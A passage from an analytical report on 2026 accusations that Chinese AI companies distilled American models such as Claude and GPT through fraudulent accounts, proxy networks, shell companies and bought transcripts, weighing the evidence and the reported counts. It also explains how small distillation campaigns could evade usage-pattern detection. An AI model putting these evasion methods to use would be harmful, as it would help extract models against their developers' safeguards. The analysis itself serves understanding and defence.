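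The agencies also list the American models each company used. They claim, for example, that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' finding that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-year.

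Anthropic published much larger counts on 10 September. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) give the figures for other companies. The table combines the September figures with the February counts.

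| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Z.AI | June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
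| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The September report also covers two companies without giving counts. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from a data supplier and MiniMax had run a network of proxies through a shell company. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions from 25,000 accounts in six weeks, according to CyberScoop. The 28.8 million may overlap with the figure in the table.

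On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to obtain the hidden reasoning of the company's models. Anthropic and Google have reported broadly similar attempts. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, and related activity from more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded.

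In October the technology news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had made extensive use of GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. In November OpenAI attributed some further distillation attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. OKdiario reports that OpenAI was acting against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

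Few of the companies have answered in detail. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was distilled from other models, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to CNA's request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, also called the accusations groundless.

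The ministry is right that distillation is common. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. But that doesn't rebut the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because they can't see the account records behind them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. On the Astra allegations, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that similar outputs don't prove one model learned from another.

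The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips and cites distillation as a reason to keep them. It also shares intelligence with the authorities, so the government's advisory may partly repeat what the companies reported. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run their own servers and have reported campaigns against their own models, so large-scale distillation probably took place, even if some of the attributions are wrong.

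In the advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek used twelve models to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025, but most of those twelve came out later. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out that summer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already available, as was GPT-4o mini, if that is what the agencies mean by "GPT-4 Mini".

The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. It could have trained the May version of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7 or the Gemini 2.5 previews. But the agencies date all of the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. DeepSeek could not have used most of the listed models to train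 the original R1, which made the company famous.

The list for Moonshot seems loose as well. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same image generator. (Nano Banana has nothing to do with Gemini Nano, the phone model.)

The claim about Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that this was a distillation case. The case appears to be Z.AI's, since Infobae reports that Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up when the safeguards proved difficult. Infobae's account of Moonshot mentions mostly Opus. The agencies may have other sources, or Moonshot may have bought Fable data from a third party, but the public documents do not resolve the discrepancy.

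Infobae reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba used Claude transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba appears to have released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, so those models can't have learned from exchanges between May and July. Either Alibaba had collected earlier data or the claim concerns later releases.

### What the counts can't show

Even if every reported count is accurate, a count such as DeepSeek's first 150,000 exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. Plain fine-tuning on 200,000 GPT-5 answers barely changed the chat scores of Ye and colleagues' Qwen models, while 1,000 examples greatly improved s1's performance in mathematics. What the attackers asked and how they used the answers matter far more than the number of exchanges.

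Alibaba's total is equally hard to interpret, because it is compatible with either a small or a very large contribution to Qwen. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million of them would contain 151 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the 36 trillion Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen3. But DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to turn open models into strong reasoning models, and Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times as large.

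Many of the exchanges may not have become training text. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers during reinforcement learning, and that the companies also used it to generate tasks. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary software development. Anthropic also says proxy services mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which makes both harder to count. The counts also leave out any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect and transcripts that companies bought from others.

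The agencies nevertheless call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence doesn't establish that, because a company can also spend heavily on something that only supplements its other work. Testing the claim would require comparing versions of the same base model trained with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could do.

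The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek states in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data, so the low figure is poor evidence for or against distillation.

### The accused companies' own base models

All eight companies named by Anthropic or the agencies have large models of their own. The table below gives the sizes the companies published. Where the model in an allegation is newer or its size is unclear, the table lists an earlier model from the same company. Each model uses only some of its parameters for each token, except possibly SenseTime's, whose active parameter count is unclear.

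| Company | Base model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B-A22B, April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| MiniMax | M2, October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion |
| StepFun | Step 3, July 2025 | 321 billion | 38 billion |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
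| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 | 309 billion | 15 billion |
| SenseTime | SenseNova V6, April 2025 | Over 600 billion | Unclear |

As far as outsiders can tell, each company pretrained its own model. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining for V3, and Moonshot 15.5 trillion for K2. The companies would have used the distilled text mostly after pretraining, to teach the base model to reason, write code and use tools. Moonshot's alleged use of Fable 5 fits this order. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was available by July, which left no time to pretrain a frontier model on the data.

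A phone model would be a very poor substitute for these base models. Kimi K2 uses more than ten times as many parameters for each token as Apple's 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core has in total. A developer could in principle expand a small model into a larger one, but would still have to do most of the pretraining, and Moonshot did not need anyone else's weights for that.

The argument is weaker for companies that want small models. Xiaomi makes phones and Alibaba publishes Qwen models with less than a billion parameters, so either might have a use for a shipped student from Google or Apple. But these companies can make better-documented students themselves. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes training its smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones, including by matching their probabilities. Alibaba therefore already has the main thing an extracted student might offer, which is a small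 model trained on a much larger model's logits, and it also has the original weights and the training code. When DeepSeek wanted small versions of R1, it started from open Qwen and Llama models.

These companies also draw on many teachers and change them quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies' list for DeepSeek includes models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. IBTimes UK cites unnamed sources who claim that tighter defences at Anthropic pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI. An extracted Gemini Nano might make Gemini's answers slightly easier to learn from, but it would have no special relation to Claude or GPT.

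Better defences could make a head start more valuable by limiting how many answers an attacker can get. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by that much, it would still have 1.5 million to 15 million. That is more than the 800,000 examples that removed most of Qwen's lead over Llama in mathematics, so a company of this size could probably still make up for most of the head start an extracted student would give.

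### Whether any campaign used an extracted student

Neither the joint advisory nor Anthropic's February post mentions anyone copying a model off a device. Both describe access through APIs, cloud platforms, paid subscriptions and resellers, and press accounts of the later reports describe similar routes. Only a campaign against Gemini could have used a student of its target model that is known to have shipped on devices.

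The closest thing in the advisory to an extracted on-device student is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which the agencies list among Moonshot's sources of training data. That makes it a teacher, and the agencies do not claim that Moonshot started from its weights. Moonshot may have wanted large amounts of cheap text with visible reasoning. An extracted student could also supply such text, but gpt-oss is easier to run.

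### Closed models' text inside open ones

If Anthropic's claim about Qwen is true, it may weaken the usual argument for starting from an extracted student, which is that the student has already learned from a frontier model and an open model has not. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models, so an attacker might be able to download one that learned from Claude transcripts. No shipped student of Claude is publicly known, so such a Qwen model could be the closest available substitute.

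Small Qwen models could also benefit without being trained directly on Claude's text. Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models to match the probabilities of larger ones. If it fine-tuned a large Qwen on the transcripts and then trained a small one this way, the small one would learn some of Claude's skills.

There are several reasons for caution. Alibaba has not confirmed the claim. It also keeps some of its models closed, so the transcripts may have gone mainly into models that the public can't download. A small Qwen model may lack the capacity to learn much of what the transcripts taught the large one. Text may also pass on little beyond the skills it demonstrates, as Yu and colleagues found with DeepSeek's financial reasoning. Claude's programming transcripts could therefore improve Qwen's programming without making Qwen resemble Claude in other ways.

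Whether or not the allegation is true, open models have had some exposure to closed models' answers through web data. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's web data included answers from OpenAI's models, and other developers who collect recent web pages probably pick up such answers too, even if they try to filter them out. However, answers scattered across web pages are much less useful for distillation than millions of answers to chosen questions.

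### Smaller attackers

Public reports contain much less about small attackers, because the signs developers look for come mostly from scale. Help Net Security lists constant use at all hours, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across groups of accounts. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba averaged about 850 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Someone collecting 1,000 answers over a month would send about 33 requests a day, which is normal for a programmer. Anthropic also says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and new, so it might have left out a small, unremarkable campaign even if it had found one.

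Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that some small group is training an extracted student on API answers, and a 5% chance that a public report would mention the group if it existed. If no report mentions one, the probability falls only slightly:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.19$$

If a campaign did start from an extracted on-device model, the chance that a report would mention it could well be below 5%. Copying a model off a phone leaves no trace on an API provider's servers, and the hobbyists who converted Gemini Nano are known only because they posted their work online. Anthropic says it followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the model's launch, but it was watching requests to Claude, which would look the same whichever weights MiniMax was training.
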